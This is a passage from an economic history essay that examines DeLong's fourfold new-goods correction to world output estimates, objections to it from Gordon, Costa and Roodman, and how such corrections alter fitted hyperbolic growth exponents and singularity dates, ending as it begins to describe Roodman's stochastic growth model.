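The constant rate after 1800 is harder to defend than the factor's overall size. Gordon (2015), in *Productivity, Prices, and Measurement*, argues that most of the American gains missing from GDP came between 1870 and 1940, with further improvements until 1970. His examples include fresh meat from refrigerated railway cars, mail-order catalogues for farm families, and running water and sewers in the cities. He also cites calculations by Nordhaus in which including the value of longer lives raises the growth of American income per head from 2.05% to 4.2% a year in 1900–1950, and from 2.1% to 3.5% in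 1950–2000. Longer life is a broader benefit than DeLong meant to capture, but the calculation suggests that unmeasured gains were spread unevenly over time.

Costa (2000), in *American Living Standards, 1888-1994*, uses household spending on food and recreation to estimate the bias in the official price index, and dates it differently. As families grow richer, they usually spend a smaller share of their income on food. If that share falls faster than measured income can explain, the index has probably overstated inflation. Costa finds that the index understated inflation by 0.1 percentage points a year between 1888 and 1919 and overstated it by 0.7 points a year afterwards. This does not fit easily with Gordon's account of the same decades. Her method may miss some of the gains he has in mind, such as safer water, because they need not change how a family divides its budget. Neither account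 supports a constant rate of bias from 1800.

The world probably gained from new goods later than the United States did, because in both 1850 and 1900 most people lived in countries where few could afford them. Yet DeLong's correction adds as much growth per year in the early nineteenth century as in the late twentieth.

### New goods before 1800

Roodman did not use DeLong's correction because the reasoning behind it seems to apply before 1800 too. He points out that the quality and variety of products improved in many places between 800 and 1800. He could not quantify those gains, so he made no adjustment at any date.

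The variety of goods increased between 1000 and 1800. Europeans began to buy spectacles, printed books, tea, coffee and tobacco, and sugar went from a rarity to a common purchase.

The contrast is greater over longer periods. Book and Sword compares a forager in 10,000 BC, who owned a handful of things made from local materials, with an Italian under Augustus. The Italian lived in a sturdy brick building and owned several boxes' worth of possessions, which specialists had made from materials from hundreds of miles away, though he may have eaten worse than the forager and been ill more often. In DeLong's unadjusted series, average income rises by only 17% between 10,000 BC and the year 1. The adjusted series shows the same rise because it divides both figures by 3.7. Augustan Italy was an unusually rich part of the world, so the global average would have changed less than this comparison suggests,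 but DeLong's correction assumes that greater variety added nothing over this period.

A defender of DeLong can reply that the early gains were too small to matter much. Under his own rule, if a tenth of world spending in 1800 went to goods unknown in 1000, the factor would be 1/0.9, or 1.11, which comes to 0.013 percentage points a year over eight centuries. If the share were half, the factor would be 2 and the rate 0.087 points. A tenth is more plausible, since most people lived on the land and consumed mainly basic food, fuel and cloth. Both rates are far below 0.69 points.

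DeLong's view of early innovation implies an even smaller correction. In the 2014 reprint he calls its pace "glacial" and says that in the very distant past it took two hundred years to achieve the relative change that now takes twelve months. Taken literally, this would make the correction rate one two-hundredth of 0.69 points and add about 3.5% to output over a thousand years.

Variety also declined at times. In a later passage that Book and Sword quotes, DeLong writes that the western provinces produced far fewer conveniences and luxuries after the fall of Rome, although thighbones show that people there were taller and better fed. A full correction for variety would have to be negative for those provinces in that period.

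However, income per head grew very slowly, by 0.047% a year between 1000 and 1800 in the unadjusted series. An extra 0.013 percentage points would raise that rate by more than a quarter, and an extra 0.087 points would nearly triple it.

The objection is strongest against the correction's sudden start in 1800. In the unadjusted series, income per head grows by about 0.17% a year in both 1750–1800 and 1800–1850. In the adjusted series, growth rises from 0.18% to 0.86% a year, almost entirely because the correction begins in 1800. No burst of new goods reached the world's consumers that year. A correction that started low in the early modern period and rose through the nineteenth century would fit the history better, though nobody has the spending data to determine exactly how fast it should rise.

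### Incomes too low to live on

Another objection is that a large correction implies very low past incomes. Hulten raised it against Nordhaus, whose high estimate put average American income in 1800 at $90 a year. Robert Gordon extended the calculation further back and named the problem in *Apparel Prices 1914-93 and the Hulten/Brueghel Paradox* (2005).

Gordon's *The Boskin Report* (2006) reports that if price indexes had overstated inflation by 1.5% a year since 1569, the median income in that year would have been $5.60 at modern prices, enough for 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day and nothing else. Gordon chose 1569 because Pieter Brueghel the Elder died that year. Brueghel's paintings are full of well-fed, well-dressed people and solid houses.

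DeLong's correction is less than half as large and stops in 1800, but it leads to a milder version of the same problem. An income of $109 a year is 30 cents a day, which on Clark's figures would buy about 410 calories of bread. The lowest adjusted income since the year 1 is $89, in 1300, which would buy about 330 calories a day. These are world averages, so many people would have had less.

The best reply is that the adjusted figures measure the value of choice as well as the quantity of goods, so they cannot be converted into calories. In both series, the average person in the year 1 consumes the same food, cloth and fuel, worth $404 at 1990 prices. In the adjusted series, this consumption is worth $109 because people had few kinds of goods to choose from. If DeLong had made the two series meet in 1800, early incomes would not look impossibly low, and the growth rates would be the same.

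DeLong does not seem to treat the adjusted figures as descriptions of daily life either. In a passage that Book and Sword reproduced in 2020, he puts the standard of living of a typical inhabitant of the Roman Empire at no more than $2.50 a day. That is roughly $1.25 to $1.50 in 1990 dollars, much closer to the unadjusted $1.11 a day than to the adjusted 30 cents.

The reply shows that DeLong's figures do not imply mass starvation, but it does not fully answer the objection. DeLong's adjustment implies that a person with $404 in the year 1 was as well off as a person with $109 in 1990. But someone with $109 a year in 1990 could not have bought enough food to survive, however many other goods were on sale. DeLong's factor applies the same proportional gain to everyone, although variety is worth little to a person who has to spend almost everything on food.

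The Sears catalogue comparison illustrates this. Bresnahan and Gordon expect that most people with $1,000 would want to spend the first two or three hundred at 1893 prices, on things like steak at 50 cents a pound and work trousers at $2.29, and the last few hundred on video recorders and other modern goods. Someone with only $200 would presumably choose the 1893 catalogue and lose nothing by it.

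DeLong's thought experiment also relies on the preferences of a well-paid professor in 1998, whose habits had formed around modern goods. Bresnahan and Gordon make a similar point about cars. Losing its car would leave a suburban family very badly off, but that family's grandparents lived within walking distance of the shops and needed a car less. If DeLong had asked someone in 1800 his question, the answer might have been well below four.

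A simple change to the calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the first $300 of income always goes to basic needs, for which new goods make no difference, and that DeLong's correction applies only to the rest. The $300 is purely illustrative, chosen because it is a little below the lowest income in the unadjusted series. Income in the year 1 is then

300 + (404 − 300)/3.7 = $328

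and income in 1800 is $414 by the same method. Between 1800 and 1990 income per head rises 12.6-fold, compared with 7.2-fold in the unadjusted series and 27-fold in the adjusted one. The average correction rate over the period falls from 0.69 points a year to 0.29.

A correction that takes poverty into account is smaller than DeLong's and more concentrated in recent times. The correction rate averages 0.48 points between 1900 and 1990, but only 0.12 points in the nineteenth century, when most income still went to basic needs. Before 1800 it is slightly negative, because most of the growth in those centuries came from income above $300, which this method counts at little more than a quarter of its unadjusted amount.

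Gordon resolves the paradox by arguing that the bias must have been zero or even negative at some point in the past. He looked for evidence in the prices of two necessities, clothing and housing. For clothing, he collected more than 16,000 observations from Sears catalogues between 1914 and 1993. The usual method tracks the price of an identical dress from year to year, so it does not capture price increases that sellers introduce with new models. Gordon compared it with a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how much each feature of a dress adds to its price and can therefore compare different models. Between 1914 and 1988, the hedonic index for women's dresses rose 2.9% a year faster than the identical-dress index and 1.3% a year faster than the official index.

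Gordon and Todd van Goethem found a similar problem with rents, for which the official index understated inflation by about 1% a year for most of the period from 1914 to 2003. Landlords often raise the rent between tenants, and the official survey, which questioned tenants, missed many of these increases.

Errors of this kind make measured growth too high, so correcting them would offset part of a new-goods correction. If they affected a third of all spending at 1% a year, correcting them would take about 0.33 points off DeLong's 0.69. But the evidence for them comes from American statistics for the twentieth century. Gordon does not show that they also occurred in other countries or before 1914, so a negative bias in earlier centuries is possible but not established.

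The subsistence objection also limits how much growth can be added before 1800 to answer Roodman's objection, because any addition lowers the estimates of earlier incomes. Adding 0.013 percentage points a year between 1000 and 1800 would reduce adjusted income in the year 1 only from $109 to $98. But if the full 0.69 points applied back to the year 1, average income then would have been less than a twentieth of a cent a year. Even if such figures measure choice and not calories, it is hard to believe that new goods have made people nearly a million times better off since then. The correction rate must therefore have been far lower for most of history than DeLong's rate for the last two centuries, even if it was not exactly zero.

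## What a correction does to a hyperbolic curve

If measured output followed an exactly hyperbolic curve, none of the corrections described so far would change its singularity year, though most of them would lower its scale exponent. In practice, the corrections do change the singularity years that researchers estimate, because historical data are only roughly hyperbolic.

Let Y be measured output, F the correction factor and Z corrected output, so that

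Z = F × Y

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. If g is measured growth and c is the correction rate, which is the growth rate of F, then

corrected growth = g + c

The examples below use a single measured curve, with B = 0.5 and growth of 4% a year today. Its waiting time, 1/(Bg), is 50 years. With x years left, growth is 1/(Bx), which here is 2/x, so growth was 0.1% a year when 2,000 years were left and 0.5% when 400 were left. Output is proportional to 1/x², so it has risen 1,600-fold since growth was 0.1%.

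### A factor that stays finite

DeLong's correction multiplies output growth since 1800 by four. Four times a finite number is still finite, and four times a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, so corrected output reaches infinity exactly when measured output does. The same is true for any other finite, positive factor.

On the example curve, output quadruples whenever the time left before the singularity halves. With 50 years left, a correction that multiplies output by four raises it to the level that measured output will reach 25 years later. This lead is always half the time left, so it falls to five years with ten years left, six months with one year left, and zero at the singularity.

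If measured output instead grows at a steady 3% a year, multiplying it by a constant factor of four means corrected output is always about 47 years ahead of measured output. Corrected output is still finite at every date, so the correction does not create a singularity.

The principle holds beyond price indexes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is about AI systems that speed up AI research, applies it to different ways of measuring progress. If each of two measures grows without limit whenever the other does, then either both have a singularity or neither does, although one may grow much faster than the other.

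A correction would bring forward the date when the curve reaches infinity only if the correction factor became infinite before measured output did. In the variety formula, that would happen only if people stopped buying old goods altogether. Even if old goods took only 1% of spending, the factor would be 100 with an elasticity of substitution of 2.

### A correction proportional to measured growth

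Suppose the price index misses k percentage points of growth for every point measured. The correction rate is then c = kg. F grows k times as fast as Y, so F is proportional to Y^k and corrected output is proportional to Y^(1+k).

Corrected growth is (1 + k)g, which is still proportional to Y^B. But Y^B is the same as (Y^(1+k))^(B/(1+k)), so in terms of corrected output the exponent is

B/(1 + k)

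The waiting time is

1 / [B/(1 + k) × (1 + k)g] = 1/(Bg)

which is what it was before the correction. With k = 0.25, the exponent in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and growth rises from 4% to 5%. The singularity is still 50 years away.

*Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay on growth after advanced AI, helps to explain why multiplying every growth rate by 1.25 doesn't change the date at which the curve reaches infinity. It separates the exponent from the speed at which events unfold. If history had run a thousand times faster, a researcher would estimate the same exponent. Running the example 1.25 times faster would keep the exponent at 0.5, raise growth to 5% and cut the wait to 40 years. A correction changes the amount of output at each date but not the timing of events. Output then has to rise by a larger percentage to produce the same percentage rise in growth, so the exponent falls.

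A correction can also raise the exponent, if official figures overstate growth. Suppose it removes a fifth of official growth at every date, so that k is −0.2. Growth then falls to 3.2%, the exponent rises to 0.625, and the wait is again 50 years.

A positive k, however large, cannot bring the exponent down to zero. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman makes the related point that whether B equals 1 matters much less than whether it is above zero. His growth model contains a more general version of the rule for powers. When technology, capital, population and other inputs all explode together, output explodes on the same date but with a smaller exponent, which is half that of the inputs in one of his examples.

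World output appears to be proportional to the square of world population. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, Korotayev and Malkov (2012) fitted curves to Maddison's figures for the years 1 to 1973. Population fitted best with B = 1 and output with B = 0.5, as this relationship implies. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives the same curve for output from a different model. If the relationship were exact, both curves would reach infinity in the same year, but the fitted years are 2014 for population and 2006 for output. The eight-year gap suggests that exact results about curves do not hold exactly for data.

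### A constant correction rate

Now suppose the price index is off by the same number of percentage points every year, however fast the economy is growing. Correcting the error raises slow growth by a much larger proportion than fast growth. Adding 0.05 points raises early growth in the example from 0.1% to 0.15%, an increase of half, but raises modern growth only from 4% to 4.05%.

We can estimate the exponent from two dates by dividing the logarithm of the rise in growth by the logarithm of the rise in output. On the measured curve, growth rises 40-fold and output rises 1,600-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.5. With the correction, growth rises only 27-fold, but output rises about 4,200-fold because the added 0.05 percentage points of annual growth compound to a factor of 2.65 over 1,950 years. This lowers the exponent to 0.39.

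A correction too small to notice in any modern growth figure removes about a fifth of the measured acceleration. A correction of 0.5 points a year would lower the exponent between the two dates to 0.12.

The subsistence objection rules out a rate that high over two thousand years, but it does not rule out 0.05 points.

The true singularity year stays the same here too, since adding a constant rate to growth multiplies output by a factor that is finite at every date. But the corrected curve is no longer exactly hyperbolic. It looks almost exponential in the distant past, when the constant rate made up much of total growth, and resembles the measured curve more closely as growth speeds up. Putting the exponent of 0.39 and today's growth of 4.05% into the waiting-time formula would therefore give 63 years, although the corrected curve reaches infinity in 50.

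Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried a similar correction in the other direction. When fitting accelerating curves to world output and stock-market indices, they tested the effect of removing a constant 4% a year for inflation. The general pattern remained, but they did not trust the resulting numbers because actual inflation had varied so much.

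### A correction that starts at one date

DeLong's correction rate is zero before 1800 and about 0.69 percentage points a year afterwards. Suppose a correction of 0.7 points starts in the example when 400 years are left. Corrected growth jumps from 0.5% to 1.2% before output has had time to change. Measured growth takes another 233 years to reach 1.2%.

No single hyperbola fits both sides of such a break, and the estimated exponent depends heavily on which dates the researcher compares:

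| Dates compared (years before the singularity) | Measured exponent | Corrected exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 300, either side of the break | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 and 50, the whole period | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Just after 400, and 50 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The correction strengthens the acceleration in the centuries around the break but weakens it over the whole period. The weakening is more surprising, because the correction adds 0.7 points to modern growth and nothing to early growth, raising the ratio of modern to early growth from 40 to 47. But the exponent compares the rise in the growth rate with the rise in output, and corrected output rises 11.6 times as much as measured output. Because corrected output grows more than 18,000-fold, a 47-fold rise in the growth rate is weak acceleration.

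### What would raise the exponent

The exponent rises only if the correction rate rises proportionally faster than measured growth does, and even then it may not.

Let a be the percentage by which the measured growth rate rises each year, and b the percentage by which the correction rate rises each year. For example, if growth goes from 2% to 2.02% in a year, a is 1%. On a hyperbolic curve, a = Bg.

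Corrected growth then rises each year by the weighted average

(ga + cb) / (g + c)

The exponent is the percentage rise in growth that goes with a 1% rise in output, so we divide this by corrected growth:

corrected exponent = (ga + cb) / (g + c)²

Without a correction, this reduces to a/g, which is B. For the corrected exponent to be larger than a/g, we need

g(ga + cb) > a(g + c)²

Multiplying out and cancelling ag² from both sides leaves

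b > a × (2 + c/g)

In proportional terms, the correction rate must therefore rise more than twice as fast as measured growth. When the correction is small, it must more than quadruple each time measured growth doubles.

The condition for an earlier date is easier to meet. The waiting-time formula uses the product of the exponent and growth, which for the corrected series is (ga + cb)/(g + c). This is larger than a whenever

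b > a

The table shows the effect of a correction of 0.5 percentage points when measured growth is 2% a year and B is 0.5. The measured growth rate is rising by 1% of itself each year, and the waiting time without a correction is 100 years. Corrected growth is 2.5% in every row.

| Yearly rise in the correction rate (%) | Corrected exponent | Waiting time from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 125 |
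| 1 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 83 |
| 2.25 | 0.50 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 71 |

If the correction rate rises by between 1% and 2.25% a year, the exponent falls but the estimated date of the singularity still moves closer. That date is found by extending a hyperbola from the corrected level of output, its growth rate and its acceleration at one moment. The underlying singularity moves only if the correction factor becomes infinite.

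A new-goods correction seems unlikely to have met the stricter condition for long. DeLong's rate is constant after 1800, so it meets neither condition except at the moment it starts. If most of the missing American gains came between 1870 and 1940, as Robert Gordon thinks, the rate would have risen quickly and later fallen, which might raise the exponent in the nineteenth century but would lower it in the late twentieth. The correction that exempts basic needs does better, because it is close to zero when most people are poor and rises as they grow richer. But it also levels off, because it can never exceed the full rate, which applies only to income beyond basic needs.

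### Why fitted dates still move

Researchers infer the exponent and the singularity year by fitting a curve to a few dozen uncertain estimates of output. Because plagues, wars and slowdowns keep the data from following any smooth curve, quite different curves can fit almost equally well.

Korotayev and Malkov show how much the choice of B matters by fitting the same output figures with B fixed at 1 and then at 0.5. The singularity falls in 1987 with B = 1 and in 2006 with B = 0.5, and the curves account for 99.56% and 99.86% of the variation in the data, respectively. Halving B also lowers fitted growth in 1973 slightly, from 7.1% to 6.1%, so the product of B and the growth rate falls by more than half, and the wait from 1973 to the singularity rises from 14 years to 33. The date for population shifts even more, from 2014 with B = 1 to 2065 with B = 0.5.

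Those percentages overstate how well the curves fit early output. The curve with B = 0.5 puts world output in the year 1 at about $4.4 billion, while Maddison's estimate is $103 billion. This miss barely affects the measure of fit, because the method counts errors in dollars and output in 1973 was more than 150 times Maddison's estimate for the year 1. A fit that gave equal weight to equal percentage errors would give the early centuries much more influence. The choice matters a great deal for corrections such as DeLong's, which change early output by a large factor.

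Johansen and Sornette had the same problem estimating the exponent and the date together. Many combinations fitted about equally well, with typical errors that differed by a few percent at most. So they fixed the date in advance and then estimated the exponent. For population, moving the assumed date from 2030 to 2050 improved the fit to recent data but worsened the fit to early data.

The growth rate in the waiting-time formula is also the fitted rate, which may differ from actual growth. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's model predicted 7% growth for 2020, although the world economy had averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years. In the post, making the model start from 3.5% moved the year in which growth reaches 30% from 2043 to about 2075. The waiting-time formula gives a similar result, since halving g doubles the wait.

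A reader of that post asked whether better accounting for new products could bring the data back into line with the model. The reply was that statisticians in earlier centuries would have missed new goods too, so a correction might not raise recent growth relative to old growth. That doubt is sensible, and the algebra strengthens it, because in the example with a start date the exponent fell even though the correction raised modern growth relative to early growth.

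Fitting a hyperbola can even suggest a singularity where none exists. Suppose measured growth is a steady 2%, and the correction rate starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points every year. Corrected growth reaches 3% after a century and keeps rising, but corrected output is finite at every date. A researcher who extended a hyperbola from the first few years would estimate an exponent of 0.25 and a singularity in 200 years. Forethought concludes more generally that measurements over a limited stretch cannot confirm or rule out a singularity unless one already knows the form of the curve.

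The estimated wait falls as the product of the exponent and fitted growth rises, so a correction that lowers the exponent by 20% shortens the wait only if it raises fitted growth by more than 25%.

Two of Roodman's tests fell on opposite sides of this line. In one, he lowered his early output figures, by up to 63% for the oldest, and left modern ones almost unchanged. This is equivalent to a correction factor of about 2.7 spread over 12,000 years. The exponent fell from 0.55 to 0.49 and fitted growth hardly changed, so the median explosion year moved later, but only from 2047 to 2050.

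The other test switched to DeLong's output figures, with both series ending in 2000. The exponent fell by a similar proportion, 13%, but the explosion year moved from 2031 to 2022. The waiting-time formula implies that fitted growth in 2000 was about 60% higher with DeLong's figures. The new-goods correction may not explain all of these changes, because DeLong also estimated incomes before 1820 by a different method.

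## Growth rates and exponents in DeLong's two series

DeLong printed his adjusted and unadjusted series side by side, so simple arithmetic is enough to find how his fourfold factor changes measured acceleration. This comparison is not an econometric estimate. It uses only a handful of his dates and has no margins of error.

### Growth before and after 1800

The most convenient measure is log growth, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial output, divided by the number of years. In the unadjusted series, world output goes from $650.11 billion in 1800 to $945.60 billion in 1850, which gives

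ln(945.60/650.11) / 50 = 0.0075

or 0.75% a year. Log growth is slightly lower than the usual compound rate (3.92% is the same as 4.00% compounded annually). But log rates add up exactly, so the correction rate is simply the difference between the two columns. DeLong's figures give:

| Period | Unadjusted growth (% a year) | Adjusted growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1800–1850 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
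| 1850–1900 | 1.55 | 2.24 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.93 | 2.62 |
| 1950–2000 | 3.92 | 4.61 |

After 1800, the adjusted series grows 0.69 percentage points a year faster than the unadjusted series in every period. This difference nearly doubles growth in the early nineteenth century but adds less than a fifth to growth in the late twentieth.

The correction makes the break at 1800 much sharper. Without it, output grows only 1.2 times as fast in 1800–1850 as in the previous half-century, and the growth rate then roughly doubles after 1850 and again after 1950. With it, the growth rate rises 2.3-fold at 1800, a larger factor than at any later break. Someone looking for the start of modern growth would probably pick 1850 in the uncorrected series and 1800 in the corrected one.

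Neither series is a reliable guide to growth around 1800. DeLong projected incomes before 1820 from population growth and took later ones from Maddison, so the 0.75% growth rate is calculated from a projected figure for 1800 and a Maddison-based one for 1850. Some of the change in growth then may come from the change of method.

After 1800 the correction has the opposite effect, weakening the acceleration in proportional terms. Between 1800–1850 and 1950–2000, growth rises 5.2-fold in the unadjusted series but only 3.2-fold in the adjusted one. The rise is about 3.2 percentage points in both series, because the correction adds the same amount to growth in both periods. The scale exponent is a proportional measure, so it reflects the weaker acceleration.

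### Exponents from pairs of periods

Two periods are enough to calculate a scale exponent, again by dividing the logarithm of the rise in growth by the logarithm of the rise in output. Each period needs a single level of output, and a reasonable choice is the geometric mean of its first and last figures, which is halfway between them on a log scale. In the unadjusted series, this level rises 18.3-fold, from $784 billion for 1800–1850 to $14.35 trillion for 1950–2000. Growth rises 5.2-fold, so the exponent is about 0.57. In the adjusted series, the level rises 51.5-fold, from $251 billion to $12.9 trillion, but growth rises only 3.2-fold, so the exponent is about 0.30.

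Each doubling of output goes with 48% faster growth in the unadjusted series and 23% faster growth in the adjusted one. The adjustment removes half the measured acceleration since 1800, although it raises the growth rate in every period.

The waiting time is 1/(B × g), as before. If the average growth rate for 1950–2000 stands for growth in 1975, the results for four different starting periods are:

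| Earlier period, compared with 1950–2000 | Unadjusted exponent | Adjusted exponent | Unadjusted wait from 1975 (years) | Adjusted wait from 1975 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC to the year 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 45 | 43 |
| 1750–1800 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 45 | 48 |
| 1800–1850 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 45 | 73 |
| 1850–1900 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 64 | 91 |

The correction lowers the exponent in every row, but its effect on the singularity year depends on where the comparison starts. With 1800–1850 as the earlier period, the correction postpones the singularity from about 2020 to 2048. Moving the earlier period back fifty years leaves the unadjusted exponent unchanged, but raises the adjusted one from 0.30 to 0.45 and makes the adjusted singularity 25 years earlier. This is because the adjusted series' jump at 1800 now falls between the two periods and counts as acceleration. The dependence on 1800 is uncomfortable,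 because DeLong chose that year as a convenient date for separating old goods from new.

Over the longest span, DeLong's correction brings the singularity only about two years closer. The growth rate rises 55-fold in the unadjusted series and 64-fold in the adjusted one, while output rises about 1,250-fold and 4,200-fold, respectively. The correction lowers the exponent by 11% but raises growth in 1950–2000 by 18%, and these changes nearly cancel in the waiting-time formula.

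The long-span result depends little on how DeLong estimated ancient incomes. His third version, which keeps the correction but holds income per head constant before 1500, gives an exponent of 0.51 and the same wait of 43 years.

Other work on the same data roughly supports the two-period estimates of the scale exponent, 0.56 and 0.50. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots the doubling time of world output against its level, using the unadjusted series with one added observation for 2013. It finds that when the economy doubles in size, the yearly increase in output rises by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. With exponential growth the factor would be 2^1, so the scale exponent, which is the excess over 1, is between 0.5 and 0.75. Roodman's statistical model, which uses all the observations from 10,000 BC to 2000, gives 0.517 on DeLong's figures.

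### Adding gains before 1800

DeLong's correction assumes that new goods added nothing before 1800, which is Roodman's main objection to it. A simple test is to add a second fourfold gain and spread it evenly over the years from 1000 to 1800. This adds

ln 4 / 800 = 0.0017

or 0.17 percentage points a year. Growth in those centuries rises from 0.20% to 0.37% a year. The jump at 1800 also becomes smaller, 1.8-fold instead of 2.3-fold, because growth just before it is now higher.

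The same comparison of 5000 BC to the year 1 with 1950–2000 now gives an exponent of about 0.43 instead of 0.50, and puts the singularity about 51 years after 1975 instead of 43. Both periods lie outside the centuries that the new correction changes, so their growth rates stay the same. But there is now four times as much growth in output between them, which lowers the exponent. Since growth in 1950–2000 has not changed, the lower exponent makes the singularity later.

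Each additional doubling of output in the gap between the two periods delays the date by about 3.6 years, whether it comes in the eleventh century or the eighteenth. Spreading the fourfold gain evenly from 5000 BC to the year 1 instead has almost the same effect, with an exponent of 0.42 and a wait of 51 years. In that case the correction raises early growth as well as the total increase in output.

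Allowing for new goods before 1800 weakens the long-run acceleration and postpones the fitted explosion. The size of the effect is less clear, because a fourfold gain before 1800 is almost certainly too large. It would reduce adjusted income per head in the year 1 from $109 to about $27, which makes the subsistence objection much stronger.

Hersh and Voth's *Sweet Diversity* provides a more realistic scale by estimating how much English consumers gained from sugar, tea and coffee, which hardly anyone there consumed in 1600. By 1800 the average person consumed about 23 pounds of sugar a year, and working-class households spent nearly a tenth of their budgets on the three goods. Conventional real-wage series for the period are based largely on the prices of bread, wheat and beer, so they miss most of this change.

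Hersh and Voth estimate the gain in two ways. Inferring it from how strongly purchases responded to price changes generally gives 10–14% of income. Following prices and purchases over the whole two centuries gives 7–9%. The result is sensitive to the elasticity, as it was for modern goods. With one set of elasticity estimates from earlier research, the gain from sugar alone reaches 32%.

If the whole world had gained 10% in this way, the long-span wait would be half a year longer. A gain of 32% would make it about a year and a half longer. These three goods are only some of those that were new by 1800, which also included printed books and spectacles. But England was unusually rich and well supplied with imports, and people in China had been drinking tea for centuries. A correction for new goods between 1000 and 1800 therefore seems unlikely to move the date by more than a few years, unless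 it is far larger than this evidence suggests.

### What two periods leave out

The long-span waits of 45 and 43 years put the singularity, when projected output becomes infinite, in about 2020 and 2018. Both dates have passed without one. Comparing the two series is more informative than either date because it shows how much the correction alone changes the result.

The dates are also approximate, because the formula treats average growth over fifty years as growth at the midpoint, and growth on a hyperbola rises fast enough within fifty years for this to matter. If we instead keep each exponent and draw the curve exactly through DeLong's output figures for 1950 and 2000, the long-span singularity years become about 2025 without the correction, 2023 with it, and 2030 with the second fourfold gain as well. The order is the same, but each date is about five years later, and the last is still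 in the future.

The problem at the other end is worse, because a hyperbola with the exponent of 0.56 through the unadjusted figures for 5000 BC and the year 1 reaches infinity in about AD 770. Actual output fell behind that curve, growing by 0.06% a year between the years 1 and 1000, slightly more slowly than in the five millennia before. The two-period method misses this because it relates growth to the level of output without testing when output reached that level. AI Impacts found similar instability when it projected its own trend from different points in history. The predicted explosion was around 2100 when the projection started from the years 500 to 1000, but in the late twentieth century when it started from any time between 1300 and 1950.

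The choice of early period matters more than the correction. Using the years 1 to 1000 instead of 5000 BC to the year 1 raises the exponent to 0.82 without the correction and 0.69 with it, and shortens the wait until the singularity to about 31 years in both cases. Because the two-year difference between the waits disappears when the early period changes, it is not evidence that new goods bring the singularity closer.

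Errors in the ancient figures can distort the results just as much. DeLong's population figures come from Kremer, and *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Multiplying only the output figure for 5000 BC by eight, to match the one outlying population estimate for that date, raises the exponents to 0.80 and 0.69 and shortens the waits to about 32 and 31 years.

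DeLong's modern figures are firmer than his early ones, but those for 1995 and 2000 are projections because Maddison's data stopped in 1992. If the later period ends in 1990 instead, the long-span singularity years move from 2020 and 2018 to about 2012 and 2011.

Growth also varied a lot within the periods averaged. In both of DeLong's series, output grew by about 0.15% a year between 1000 and 500 BC, faster than the 0.10% a year between AD 1000 and 1500, when the world economy was several times larger. Output shrank between 1200 and 1300. These variations don't affect the exponents in the table, because the method uses only the values at the beginning and end of each period.

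Two periods also cannot show that growth is hyperbolic. A hyperbola has two adjustable numbers, s and B, so it can match any two combinations of growth and output, but other curves can too. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a class of curves that grow faster than any exponential yet never reach infinity. In one such curve, the growth rate rises by a fixed number of percentage points each time output doubles. When this curve is matched to DeLong's figures for 1800–1850 and 1950–2000, the growth rate doubles about every 63 years in the unadjusted series and about every 86 years in the adjusted one. The correction again weakens the acceleration since 1800, but it does not postpone a singularity, because this curve has none.

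In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman points out that if a researcher says only that output follows some curve plus an error, every curve fits, because the error can absorb any mismatch. To say that one curve fits better than another, the researcher has to specify how large the errors should be and whether one year's error affects the next, which two-period arithmetic doesn't do.

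If growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague or war that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so the effects can last for centuries. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives this as a reason for building shocks into the growth process itself. Because his model tracks how shocks accumulate, it can also allow for very uneven intervals between observations. In his series, the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

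## Roodman's stochastic model and its sensitivity to the data

Roodman wrote up his model in 2020 and posted the paper on a preprint server in May 2026. The model avoids the main limits of two-period arithmetic because it uses every observation and includes shocks in the growth process.

### Reinvestment, depreciation and shocks

Over a very short time dt, output Y changes by

dY = sY^(1+B) dt + δY dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

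The first term represents reinvestment. People put part of each year's output into things that raise later output, such as tools, schooling and research. The constant s combines the share they invest with how much the investment yields, and B is the scale exponent. With this term alone, output would follow the hyperbolic curve described in earlier sections.

The second term is depreciation. Tools wear out and people forget skills, so δ is normally negative and removes the same percentage of output each year, whatever the size of the economy. Reinvestment and depreciation balance when output is (−δ/s)^(1/B). An economy smaller than this tends to shrink, and a larger one tends to grow.

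The third term adds random shocks. W is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, whose movements are independent of earlier ones. Good and bad shocks partly cancel, so the typical total shock over four years is only twice as large as over one year. The constant σ sets the size of the shocks.

Dividing the equation by Y gives the growth rate, which averages sY^B + δ and has a typical one-year shock of σY^(B/2). With B = 0.55, an economy 100 times larger has about 13 times as much growth from investment (the sY^B term) and shocks about 3.5 times as large.

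Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable; there is no historical reason for them to grow in exactly this way. Without shocks or depreciation, X = Y^(−B) falls in a straight line and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. With them, X moves randomly, following a process that researchers in finance already knew well. An exact formula gives the probability of every level of output at any later date, including the probability that X has already hit zero. Roodman acknowledges that, because of this choice, the fitted model may misstate how random economic history was.

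The equation also does not model population, capital and technology separately. Roodman justifies this by arguing that when such inputs all feed one another, they explode together, and close to the explosion each roughly follows a one-variable equation. This argument is weaker for earlier millennia, when population growth absorbed most gains in output and kept income per head nearly flat, a pattern that a single variable cannot reproduce.

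### Predicting each observation from the last

To fit the model, Roodman takes output at one date, calculates the probability distribution for output at the next date, and checks how probable the actual figure was. He does this for every pair of neighbouring dates and chooses the parameters that make the whole series most likely.

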